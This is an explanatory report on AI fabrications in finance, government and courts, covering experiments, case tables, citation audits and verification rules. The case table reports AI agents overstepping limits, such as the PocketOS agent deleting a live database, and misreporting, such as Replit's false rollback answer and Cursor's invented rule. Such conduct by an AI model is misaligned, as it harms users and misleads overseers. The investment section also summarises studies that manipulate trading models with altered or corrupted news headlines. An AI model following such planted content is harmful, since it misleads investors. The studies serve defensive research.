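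Private investors have different reasons to keep quiet. Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* notes that users bear the loss when a trading agent makes a mistake. A broker therefore has no payout to explain, and a customer who complains may get only embarrassment. Lobstar Wilde's owner did publish his agent's mistake, which is unusual, but the agent was public entertainment and the attention helped it recover the money.

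Insurance may eventually produce better records. Since May 2025, Lloyd's of London has offered cover for businesses whose customers sue them over a faulty AI product, according to PYMNTS. Fortune describes a proposed system called ARS that would lock up funds in advance and reimburse users when an AI agent fails. Its designers expect pricing the risk to be the hardest part. Insurers normally price risk from records of past losses, and trading firms have little reason to share those records until they want to make a claim.

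## What do experiments show about AI summaries in investment decisions?

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a fund traded on an invented figure, but researchers can give a model two versions of the same information and see whether its decision changes. These experiments show that AI summaries often change investment decisions. They are weaker evidence about hallucination, because a summary can also change a decision by leaving something out.

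### Quarterly reports in 20 points

For *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues collected 300 management discussions, the part of a quarterly filing in which a company explains its results, and 297 transcripts of earnings calls with analysts. The documents came from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large US firms, and covered the first three quarters of the 2025 financial year.

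Four models condensed each document into 20 points. Klement, who writes an investment newsletter, says they were versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek. The prompt included instructions to put one fact in each point and to "select only the 20 most material facts". GPT-5.4-mini's summaries were 4–5% as long as the originals.

A second model then read either the summary or the full text and estimated the chances of three outcomes for the share's return over the next quarter: "bear" (below −5%), "bull" (above 5%) and "neutral" (in between). The researchers averaged the estimates from three readings and took the most likely outcome as the decision. They ran the test with two small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Klement reasonably treats the outcomes as sell, buy and hold, although the prompt told the models to ignore the share price, which no real investor would do.

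Models' decisions vary from run to run, so some would change even without a summary. To measure this, Lee and colleagues had the models decide again after rereading the same full text. The table shows the share of decisions that differed from the original full-text decision, averaged across the two decision models.

| What the model read | Filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The same full text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
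| GPT-5.4-mini's summary, plain prompt | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini's summary, prompt asking for context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| The better of two models' summaries, chosen by checking them against the full text | 19.5% | 19.9% |

Out of 100 filings, a rerun changes about 7 decisions and a plain summary changes about 31, so roughly 24 changes go beyond random variation between runs. For earnings calls, the figure is about 19. Klement gives higher rerun rates, about 11% for filings and 9% for calls, because his figures are for Gemini alone. Summaries changed Gemini's decisions for 33.0% of filings and 23.9% of calls, about 22 and 15 percentage points more than reruns did.

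Klement also describes the changes as going from buy to sell or the reverse, but the count includes any change of outcome, such as neutral to bull. Some of these changes may be small. The researchers measured how far the probabilities moved as follows:

distance = ½ × (|change in bear| + |change in neutral| + |change in bull|)

If the full text gives 20% bear, 50% neutral and 30% bull, and the summary gives 20%, 35% and 45%, the distance is ½ × (0 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15, and the decision changes from neutral to bull. The average distance for plain summaries of filings was 0.153, compared with 0.050 for a rerun. A typical shift can change a close decision, but it is far too small to turn a confident "buy" into a "sell".

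### The missing caveats

Lee and colleagues broke the filings into single facts to find out what the summaries had left out. They separated headline facts, such as a rise in revenue, from context, such as a comparison or a warning that the rise may not last. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the plain summaries.

The researchers then added some of the missing facts to the summaries that had changed a decision. Restoring context brought back the original decision for 37% of the filings, compared with 16–19% when they added the same number of boilerplate or random facts. The gap was narrower for earnings calls, at 33% against 19–27%. Missing context therefore explains part of the problem, but most of the changed decisions did not revert.

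In one example, management at the defence company Lockheed Martin said on an earnings call that it could not yet put a figure on the opportunity from Golden Dome and could not rule out further problems on older programmes. GPT-5.4-mini's summary listed Golden Dome as part of the "main new upside" and left out the warning about the older programmes. DeepSeek's summary kept both qualifications. Gemini made a neutral decision when given the full text or DeepSeek's summary, but a bullish one when given GPT-5.4-mini's.

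Asking for context in the prompt helped with filings, as the table shows, but the small improvement for calls could have been chance. In a smaller test that allowed longer summaries of up to 40 points, decisions still changed far more often than they did on a rerun.

### Changed decisions without hallucinations

The Lockheed summary presents an uncertain opportunity as a main source of growth, which goes beyond what management said and is arguably a hallucination. It also leaves out a warning, which is not a hallucination. Lee and colleagues did not separate decisions that changed because of unsupported claims from those that changed because of omissions, so the 31.5% is not a hallucination rate.

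The experiment also has no correct answers, so it uses the full-text decision as its standard. But a model can misjudge a long filing, and a summary might help by removing distractions. A separate test with a commercial forecasting product compared forecasts with later share returns, measuring accuracy by how well the forecasts ranked the shares. Forecasts based on plain summaries were about an eighth less accurate than those based on full texts, while forecasts based on summaries selected by checking them against the source were 8.3% more accurate. A decision that differs from the full-text one is therefore not always worse. Lee and colleagues give only these relative changes, with no margin of error, and the documents cover just three quarters.

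No human investors took part. *The State of AI in Institutional Investing*, by the investment consultancy NEPC, reports that none of the firms surveyed let AI make final investment decisions. An analyst might doubt a summary that a second model would accept. But as in ASIC's test of AI summaries, a missing caveat is hard to notice without reading the original.

Few investors have time to read 100 full filings, so without a summary they often don't read the document at all. An early study, *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), concluded that AI summaries add considerable value for investors who struggle to process so much text. In *Mitigate Information Asymmetry?*, Ko, Gao and Leung (2026) studied Bloomberg's AI summaries of earnings calls and concluded that such tools make individual analysts more efficient but do not necessarily narrow the gap between better- and worse-informed investors. A summary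 can be useful on average and still be a poor basis for a particular trade, especially if the decision is close.

### Headlines altered to mislead a trading program

In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) tested automated trading in which nobody reads the text before the trade. Their simulated program traded ten large US stocks from February 2024 to April 2025, using price forecasts and a language model's analysis of news headlines. The program returned 19.2%, against 7.9% for a version that ignored the news.

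The researchers then altered the headlines about one stock on one day, in ways a human reader would not see. One alteration stopped the model from recognising the company, and the other made the news seem worse than it was. They repeated the simulation for every combination of stock and day, about 8,000 runs. The two alterations reduced the final return by an average of 3.7 and 3.2 percentage points, respectively.

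In the worst case, altering Tesla's headlines on 28 February 2024 lowered the program's return by 17.7 points. Altering Nvidia's headlines a day later raised the return by 4.6 points. One day's headlines could have such a large effect because the program averaged news over a week and each trade changed how much money it had for later ones. The extremes therefore depend heavily on luck, and the average is a better guide than the loss of roughly 18 points reported in The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading*.

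These losses came from deception, not hallucination. Rizvani and colleagues checked about 7,000 unaltered headlines by hand and found that the models identified the company and the tone correctly every time. Their main model, FinBERT, only scores a headline as good or bad news, so it has little opportunity to invent anything. The experiment still shows how a single misreading, whatever its cause, can lead to an order and then affect later trades.

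*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) tested trading agents with corrupted news. One kind of attack never worked when the content was explicitly marked as hostile, but it worked 46% of the time when the same content blended into the news feed. An article that a model invented by accident, as may have happened with Roadzen's supposed revenue miss, would have no such marking.

### Do shared tools produce shared mistakes?

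If investors make different mistakes, those mistakes partly cancel out in the market. Shared tools could weaken that protection. Suppose N investors make errors of the same typical size, with variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is:

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

With 100 investors and independent errors (ρ = 0), the variance of their average error is 1% of σ². With ρ = 0.3, it is about 31%, and adding more investors cannot bring it below 30%.

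Using models from different companies may not do much to reduce shared errors. Klement, in *The downside of AI for investment analysis*, describes an experiment in which MIT's Andrew Lo and others gave seven models 64 scenarios for a stock with varying prices, analysts' views and volatility. According to *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company. Accurate models should agree, but the concern is that they also share errors.

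Lee and colleagues found more variety among their cheaper models. When two different models summarised the same document, their summaries led to the same decision about 75% of the time. Some models' summaries tended to make decisions more bullish and others more bearish, so investors who all relied on the same model would share its bias.

Evidence from real portfolios is mixed. The Straits Times reports that fund holdings have become more alike as AI has spread, citing *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026), but the 42% increase in similarity in that paper comes from a simulation. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses actual US filings and finds a much smaller rise. On a scale from 0 (no shares in common) to 1 (identical portfolios), average similarity rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in 2017–2022. Meng and Chen call their evidence that AI caused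 the rise "suggestive". The data end just after ChatGPT's release in 2022, so they provide almost no evidence about chatbots.

Hedge funds that use AI to predict prices have had less similar returns than other funds. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) gives an average correlation of 0.021 between their returns, compared with 0.124 for funds without AI. These funds have good reason to build systems that their rivals lack, unlike members of the public who ask the same few chatbots for stock tips.

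AI stock tips can concentrate on the same companies even without invented facts. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, collected tips from AI models every day and found that the models mainly chose companies in the news. One version of ChatGPT put 18–20% of its portfolio into Nvidia, and Claude, Grok and Gemini showed a similar concentration, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots Chase Headlines When Picking Stocks, Research Finds* (2026). On average, 41% of the money went into semiconductor stocks, Institutional Investor reports.

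People who use AI don't necessarily invest that way, though. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, linked investors' conversations with an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini to their actual trades. Using the assistant shifted their investments towards index funds by 7.6 percentage points relative to individual stocks, and their portfolios became better diversified. Their holdings may have become more alike, but through spreading risk rather than making the same mistake. Actual trades are better evidence of behaviour than a list of tips, although the study covers customers of a single platform.

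AI could also reduce the shared errors that come from people copying each other. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic herding experiments with models in place of people. The models relied more on their own information and less on market trends than people had, although they could be induced to follow the herd when told to maximise profit. This independence would help less if every investor relied on the same faulty summary.

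### Would newer models do better?

A reader of Klement's newsletter objected that the experiment on summaries used cheap, lightweight models, one of them already seven months old. This is a fair objection to the exact percentages, because a stronger model would probably keep the right caveats more often, and its decisions might vary less between runs.

However, more consistent decisions alone would not solve the problem. If Gemini changed 11% of its decisions about filings on a rerun and the average for the two models was 7.0%, Claude must have changed only about 3%. Yet summaries changed 29.9% of Claude's decisions, almost as many as the 33.0% for Gemini. Any summary 4% as long as its source must also leave out a great deal.

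A firm with thousands of documents might also never pay for a stronger model than GPT-5.4-mini, which summarised all 300 filings for $6.69, or about two cents each. Upgrading should reduce mistakes, but if *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* is right, more investors would make the remaining ones at the same time.

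## Why were the fabrications missed, and how many remain unseen?

In most known cases, someone could have caught the fabrication, often within minutes, before it had consequences. The table compares 13 of these cases. The last column grades the evidence that AI produced the false content, then the evidence that the content influenced what people did.

| Case and invention | Who accepted it | Last missed check | Action taken | Finder | Evidence |
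|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHS grant notices: five studies | HHS's Office of Population Affairs | Review before publication | New grant conditions | Legal assistant for the plaintiffs | AI inferred; influence plausible |
| Make America Healthy Again report: several studies | The commission | Review before release | Report published as a basis for policy | NOTUS reporters | AI inferred; influence plausible |
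| South Africa's draft AI policy: at least six articles | The communications ministry | Review before release | Draft opened for public comment | News24 reporters | AI inferred; influence plausible |
| Deloitte in Australia: books, articles and a judge's words | Deloitte, then the employment department | The department's comments on the draft | Report accepted and published | Chris Rudge, an academic | AI admitted; influence plausible |
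| Deloitte in Newfoundland and Labrador: at least four studies | Deloitte, then the province | Review before publication | Health plan published | Justin Brake, a reporter | AI admitted; influence plausible |
| KPMG report: other organisations' AI agents | KPMG | Comparing the claims with their sources | Promotional report published | GPTZero and the organisations named | AI inferred; no decision known |
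| West Midlands Police: a football match | The police, then the safety group | The group's reading of the report | Ban on away fans kept in place | Unclear; the force traced it to Copilot | AI admitted; influence plausible |
| KMG Wires tax assessment: three court rulings | A tax officer | Looking up the rulings | Assessment issued | Emerged in the company's court challenge | AI inferred; influence plausible |
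| Veterans Affairs: contracts priced at $34 million | DOGE's engineer | Looking over the list of prices | Contracts flagged for cancellation | ProPublica reporters | AI admitted by the engineer; influence plausible |
| Cursor: a login rule | Customers | Staff review of the bot's email, which did not exist | Some customers cancelled | Customers' complaints alerted the company | AI admitted; cancellations reported |
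| react-codeshift: a package name | A GitHub user, then people who copied the files | Reading the files before sharing them | Agents probably tried to install it | A security researcher | AI inferred; influence plausible |
| PocketOS: a guess that a deletion would affect only test data | The agent itself | A confirmation step, which did not exist | Live database deleted | The company | Hallucination plausible |
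| Roadzen: a large revenue miss | The Motley Fool, then other outlets | Comparison with analysts' forecasts | Shares fell 10.2% | Unknown | Both plausible |

People with no part in the decision found eight of the 13 fabrications, and journalists found four of those eight. In seven cases, looking up a title, a court ruling or a list of fixtures would have been enough to expose the fabrication.

The outsiders who found the errors rarely had better tools than the people who missed them, but they often had a reason to look, such as a lawsuit or an unfamiliar book credited to a colleague. In South Africa, journal editors confirmed News24's suspicions, according to ABP Live's *South Africa Pulled Its AI Policy*. The responsible minister then came close to an admission, calling AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation".

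Outsiders will always account for many of the discoveries in a list of public failures, because an official who deletes a fake study from a draft creates no incident for anyone to report. Such a list therefore can't show that insiders rarely catch fabrications. The kind of error also affects how quickly people notice it. PocketOS could hardly overlook a missing database, whereas a false footnote causes no outage and can sit in a report for months.

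### Why people accept what a machine tells them

One likely cause is what psychologists call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it, and notes that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how well people catch errors in figures attributed to AI, using a task close to office work. They showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Participants caught 82% of errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those that took a number from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31%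 of errors that broke a task rule, such as the requirement that a figure cover the whole company.

Unlike readers of a government report, they all had the source on the same screen as the claim. Even so, they were much better at comparing numbers than at judging whether a number meant what the AI said it meant. KPMG's misdescribed sources were the kind of error they found harder to catch.

Half the participants also had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, which led them to reject fewer figures. They missed more real errors but raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy barely changed. An official who questions a footnote faces a similar burden, since somebody then has to find a replacement or rewrite the sentence. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference, though it was only 75 pence. People sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it.

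Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

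Researchers Shaw and Nave studied what they call "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer in place of their own reasoning. They gave participants reasoning puzzles and the option of asking ChatGPT, which they had set up to answer some puzzles wrongly. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that, among 359 participants, those who used ChatGPT followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, accuracy fell to about 31% when the advice was faulty, yet access to the chatbot made people more confident.

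The 79.8% covers only the occasions when people chose to ask, and those who asked may have been the least sure of their own answer. Some would have got the puzzle wrong without help. But an official who asks a chatbot for studies on an unfamiliar subject is in much the same position.

Other evidence points the opposite way. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Only 9.0% of one group and 3.9% of the other followed incorrect advice, which the researchers called automation bias. Both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The experiment measured whether people switched their answers, so participants already had a judgement to compare with the machine's, whereas someone who asks for a reference often has none. That difference may explain much of the gap between the results, although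 the tasks and participants also differed.

### Does fluent writing make errors harder to see?

Shaw thinks chatbots are especially persuasive because they sound certain. In an article by Wharton Executive Education (2026), he writes that AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt" and rarely indicates that a subject is outside its area. A junior researcher might say that they only half remembered a reference, but a chatbot usually presents a made-up reference in the same format as the real ones.

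In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), participants missed some errors in chatbots' answers even though they knew the purpose of the experiment. One chatbot, Gemini, had confirmed an event that never happened. The researchers attribute the missed errors to fluent, extensive, human-sounding language. That is plausible, but proving it would require giving people the same errors in fluent and in clumsy prose and comparing how many they caught. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study of clinical reasoning that had tested the effect directly.

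A better-supported explanation is that people check less when checking is hard. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify. The AI's explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation. An invented reference may also increase trust, because it looks like a reason to believe the claim it accompanies.

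Trusting AI is also sensible much of the time, and someone who has received 50 good answers has little reason to suspect the next one. The same review cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times more likely, while incorrect advice made people less accurate than those working alone.

These experiments don't show what happened inside HHS or Deloitte. Nobody has published an account of why staff accepted the references, and they may have been busy or assumed that a colleague had checked. In the police case, the chief inspector blamed confirmation bias, which can lead people to accept a convenient claim whether it comes from a machine or a person.

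### A reference is cheap to write and expensive to disprove

A model can write a list of references in seconds. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models produce 375,440 citations on computer science topics, and between 14% and 95% were invented, depending on the model. The researchers then looked for invalid citations in 56,381 published papers. Their software checked 2.2 million references and flagged 2,530 that it could not match to a real work. Sixteen people took about a month to check those by hand.

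If they had worked on nothing else, that would be seven or eight citations per person per day. They probably worked faster than that, because two people checked each citation and they may have had other work. These were also the hardest cases, because the software had already cleared the easy ones. Only 739 of the 2,530 turned out to be invalid.

Proving that a cited study doesn't exist is slow because no single search can rule it out. The paper may be old, badly indexed or in another language. In the HHS case, the evidence on one of the five articles was still incomplete after the search.

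Using a chatbot also saves time for one person and leaves the checking to another, such as a reviewer, client or opponent. Many of them don't do it. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Of 94 researchers, 86 thought that authors were mainly responsible for accurate citations, yet 39 of them admitted copying references into their own papers without checking. The sample of reviewers is small, and because people tend to exaggerate their diligence in surveys, the real habits may be worse.

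### What a spot check would find

Most reviewers who check references at all look up only a few. South Africa's draft policy, with at least 6 fakes among 67 references, shows how much they can miss. If a reviewer picks n references at random, the chance of finding at least one fake is:

1 − C(61, n) / C(67, n)

Here C(61, n) is the number of ways to choose n references from the 61 apparently genuine ones, and C(67, n) is the number of ways to choose n from the whole list. For five references, the second term is:

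(61 × 60 × 59 × 58 × 57) / (67 × 66 × 65 × 64 × 63) = 0.616

So a reviewer who checks five references has only about a 38% chance of finding a fake. Checking 20 raises the chance to 89%, and it takes 26 to reach 95%. These chances are minimums because the list may contain more than six fakes, but they assume that the reviewer recognises a fake after looking it up.

A spot check is less likely to catch a fake when fakes are rarer. In the report from the EU's cybersecurity agency, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong, so a random check of five would find a wrong one about 24% of the time. If a list of 39 references contains one fake, the chance is 5 in 39, or 13%. So finding no problems in five references is only weak evidence that the rest are sound.

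Reviewers can do far better than checking references at random, because an expert will notice an unfamiliar title in their own field, as Rudge did.

### Where the 2.5% figure comes from

News reports about fake references often cite the statistic that more than 2.5% of academic papers published in 2025 contained at least one suspected invented citation, up from 0.3% in 2024. ABP Live attributes these figures to a study in Nature and applies them to all academic papers.

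The numbers match those in a much narrower study. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from three conferences on language processing, the field that produced LLMs. They used software to flag references that matched no known title, then checked the suspect papers by hand. They found at least one invented reference in 20 of 7,236 papers (0.28%) from 2024 and 275 of 10,606 (2.59%) from 2025.

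ABP Live also writes that the percentage "translates to" more than 110,000 papers. That is ten times as many as the three conferences published in 2025, so the number must have another source. Nature had separately reported that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might contain invalid AI-generated references, and ABP Live may have merged the two findings.

The 2.59% figure is probably too low for its own field, because Sakai and colleagues searched mainly for references to that field's conferences and to one preprint site, and gave authors the benefit of the doubt. But they warn that an invented reference does not prove that the citing author used AI, because the author may have copied it from a faulty database or reference manager. For example, Xu and colleagues found sixteen papers that cited a real study under a wrong title, apparently because a conference website's "cite" button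 supplied it.

Other audits give different rates, partly because they cover different fields and define the problem differently. Xu and colleagues found invalid citations in 1.61% of 2025 papers at eight AI and computer security conferences. The average for 2020–2024 was already 0.89%, which includes many human errors. In biomedicine, a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University found fabricated references in one in 458 papers in 2025 (0.22%) and one in 277 in early 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Critics told Retraction Watch that the team had given too few details of its AI-assisted method. The highest of the three rates for 2025 is about 12 times the lowest.

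In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) accounted for human error more neatly. They tried to match 111 million references from four large collections of papers, and counted as hallucinations only the failures above the rate seen before ChatGPT. By August 2025 this excess ranged from 0.21% of references in a biology collection to 1.91% in a social science one. Projecting to the end of the year, they estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025. The method can't identify which references are fake, but it gives the best estimate of the total.

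Review removed few of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints that contained unmatched references through to publication, and 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published versions. Topaz's team found that publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers.

### What the court counts measure

The longest public list of cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, in which the French lawyer Damien Charlotin tracks decisions where a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few where AI use was only alleged. The list had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), which sells legal data. It grew by about five cases a day, although some additions may be older decisions that Charlotin had only just found.

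National trackers are growing too. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that a Canadian tracker had recorded 284 decisions by 4 November, 230 of which involved nonexistent rulings. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed British cases in October. Both trackers overlap with Charlotin's list, so adding them to his total would count some cases twice.

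The true number must be higher than the known count. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons: many hallucinations go unnoticed, judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts that don't post them where researchers can easily search.

Even a judge's decision often leaves the AI's role unclear. Vaquill counted 587 US entries involving lawyers, and in 466 of them the database lists the AI tool as "implied" or "unidentified". Many of those cases would count as "inferred" under the grades used in this report.

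### Why neither number applies to government or finance

Calculating a fabrication rate requires knowing how many documents contain a fabrication and how many were checked. The court lists give only the first number. Nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI, or how many of those were accurate. The conference study gives both numbers, but its 2.59% rate covers researchers in one field, and the rate among biomedical researchers was much lower.

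The people involved also differ. Most of the US entries in Charlotin's database, 885 of 1,492, concern people representing themselves, who may have no access to a legal database and no colleague to read their drafts. A ministry or a bank has both, though Deloitte also had both and still missed fabrications. Each side in a court case also has an opponent with a strong interest in finding its mistakes, so they are more likely to be found than mistakes in an ordinary policy paper.

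Zhao and colleagues argue that fabrications are probably more common in government reports and company documents than in science, because science has indexes, citation rules and peer review. They are surely right that such fabrications are harder to find, but it is a guess that they are more common. They could be less common, since a typical memo cites fewer sources than a scientific paper and some agencies forbid staff to use chatbots. Measuring the rate would require checking every reference in a random sample of official reports. The public cases can't replace that sample, because reporters chose those documents for being important or suspicious.

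### Why invented figures leave so little trace

Invented sources account for most of the government and consulting cases in the table, while false numbers are central to only two of the 13. This difference probably reflects what gets detected more than what models invent. Anyone can look up the author, title and journal in a citation. But only someone with access to the company's records can check a claim such as "customer losses fell 4.2% in the third quarter", and they have to know which records, period and definition of a lost customer to use.

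The effect on the public record could be large. Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders discover one in 5 invented citations and one in 100 invented figures. If organisations acted on equal numbers of each, the record would contain 20 invented citations for every invented figure.

Readers of court filings have the sources and a reason to check them, so errors can come to light. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarises an analysis of 3,609 errors in US cases. Invented citations made up 53%, misdescriptions of real rulings 26% and false quotations 20%. A search for the case name would miss the last two kinds, which were nearly half of the errors. Misdescriptions are probably undercounted even here, because a lawyer has to read the ruling to notice one. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, made the same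 point about science, telling Retraction Watch that wholly invented references were "low-hanging fruit".

The false prices at Veterans Affairs are an exception in that they came to light, because reporters obtained the tool's output and could compare it with the contracts. Reporters don't check an investment firm's spreadsheet this way.

An anonymous story from early 2026, posted on Reddit and retold by the Vietnamese news site Soha, describes what a hidden case might look like. According to the post, a company introduced an AI agent in November 2025 to answer executives' questions about internal figures. They relied on it for three months, during which the head of sales redrew territories and the finance chief presented its numbers to the board. Then someone asked the poster to double-check one figure. Some of the agent's numbers came from the wrong period, some mixed up different products,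 and some had no source at all. The poster had asked for checks at the start and been told that this was slowing innovation.

Nobody has verified the story. The post does not name the company, and some readers doubted that executives would trust a system so completely. The story therefore doesn't belong in the table, even as a plausible case. The agent's query logs and the board presentation could confirm it, but a real company would have good reason to keep both private.

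## Which checks would have stopped them?

Four checks cover most of the known cases. The first three can stop a false claim when someone accepts it or passes it on, and the fourth comes just before an action takes effect.

| Check | What someone must open | Could have caught | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A journal index, law database or fixture list | HHS's missing studies, the tax officer's three rulings, the West Ham match | KPMG's misdescribed articles |
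| Does it support the claim? | The source itself | KPMG's case studies | A warning left out of a summary, or a source that is out of date |
| Does the figure match the records? | The contract, account or filing it came from | The $34 million contracts at Veterans Affairs | A correct figure without its context |
| Should this action go ahead? | The system or account about to change | The PocketOS deletion, Lobstar Wilde's transfer | Replit's false answer about the rollback |

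The easiest check is whether a source exists, but any real source passes it, even an irrelevant one. National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* describes an error with no sign of AI involvement. In June 2024 a US appeals court reminded lawyers to check their filings and cited Rule 6(b)(1)(B), which concerns bankruptcy appeals. It apparently meant Rule 46(b)(1)(B), on lawyers' conduct. A law firm and another judge repeated the citation, and it was still on the court's website more than two years later. Both rules exist, so only someone who read the cited rule would have noticed the error.

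A support check can also fail if it covers only the points a summary includes. Each of those points may match the filing even though the summary leaves out the warning that matters.

A figure is easy to trace while its source is known. Anyone at Veterans Affairs could have opened one of the $34 million contracts. Once an analyst pastes a number into a spreadsheet, a colleague may not know which record to open, so the analyst should note the source when pasting it.

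Approval works only if the approver sees something other than the agent's own description. Crane would presumably have refused to delete a volume labelled as the live database, but he might have agreed if the agent had described the deletion as tidying up a test volume. Approval can also slow repairs. Moonwell needed a five-day process to correct its faulty price, and borrowers kept losing collateral in the meantime.

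### Disclosing AI use or verifying the result

US courts had issued 797 orders on AI in court filings by August 2026, according to *A Spoonful Of Sugar* (Sugar, 2026). Some judges want lawyers to disclose that they used AI, and others also want them to certify that they checked its output.

Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who teaches at Washington University in St. Louis, argues in National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025) that these orders have failed. At least 300 judges had adopted them by the end of 2025, yet known cases of lawyers citing invented authorities had climbed past 716. He considers the orders redundant because, under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing already certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its arguments.

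Ryan Walter similarly argues in *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (National Law Review, 2026) that a lawyer reckless enough to ignore Rule 11 will not change because of one more certificate. He counts more than 1,500 US cases by June 2026, but that is probably the worldwide total, since Charlotin's database had only 1,492 US cases four months later.

The rising count is weak evidence that certificates don't work, because AI use was probably growing too and neither writer compares courts with and without such orders. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of cases then fell in the second and third quarters of 2026. Charlotin attributes the fall to greater awareness and better models, according to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026). The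 fall could become smaller if he later adds cases from those quarters, and nobody has shown that the orders contributed to it.

Disclosure is not enough on its own, because a reader who knows that someone used AI still doesn't know whether anyone opened the sources. Deloitte told its Australian client about one use of AI, but the errors came from another. If nearly every document carries an AI label, the label no longer helps a reviewer decide which ones to check. Disclosure is more useful after an error is found, when investigators need to know which logs to ask for.

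Several courts have moved towards requiring lawyers to verify their filings. New York's statewide rule, in force since 1 June 2026, lets lawyers use AI without disclosing it but requires them to check for invented material, according to LexBlog's *NY New Rules Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (2026). LawNext's *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations With New Rule* (2026) reports that anyone who signs a filing in Florida now vouches that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Florida's Supreme Court wanted one rule to replace local courts' differing orders on disclosure and certification, according to NY Daily Record (2026).

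The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, based in Denver, has gone further. From 1 January 2027, a signature on a filing there will certify that a human has independently verified that:

- the cited authorities exist;
- the quotations and citations are accurate;
- each authority supports the point it is cited for;
- the filing complies with the court's rules and ethical obligations.

If someone breaks the rule, the court can treat an argument as abandoned, strike out a filing or dismiss an appeal. Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026) notes that the September draft covered only documents prepared with generative AI, while the final rule covers all filings. A rule proposed in Texas is narrower and does not require a cited authority to support the point.

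When a rule covers every filing, nobody has to prove that AI caused an error. Under a similar rule for grant notices, HHS's five references would have been a breach whether a chatbot or an official had produced them.

Roberts's criticism of certificates also applies to these rules, since lawyers already had a duty to check. *Proposed Local Court Rules*, from Clark County, Washington, makes the same point that a lawyer who files invented cases still faces punishment without a special AI rule. The Tenth Circuit's rule is more specific about what lawyers must check and what happens if they don't, which may help, but it has not yet taken effect.

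### A link for every authority

Roberts proposes that lawyers link every ruling, statute and regulation they cite to an official website or a reputable legal database. A made-up ruling has no page to link to, so the lawyer should discover the problem while looking for one. The links would also save the judge's staff time. Charlotin supports the idea, according to Law360's *Attys Split Over Mandatory Hyperlinks To Curb Fake AI Cases*.

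Tyler Maulsby, a legal ethics specialist who represented the first lawyer to become notorious for fake ChatGPT citations, doubts that adding links to citations would help. He told Law360 that a chatbot can invent a web address too. Most leading legal AI tools already supply links, and lawyers have still filed fake cases because they did not check them. He also expects the work of adding links to fall hardest on small firms. Daniel Ho of Stanford likes the idea but worries that many links would lead to expensive databases that not every lawyer can open.

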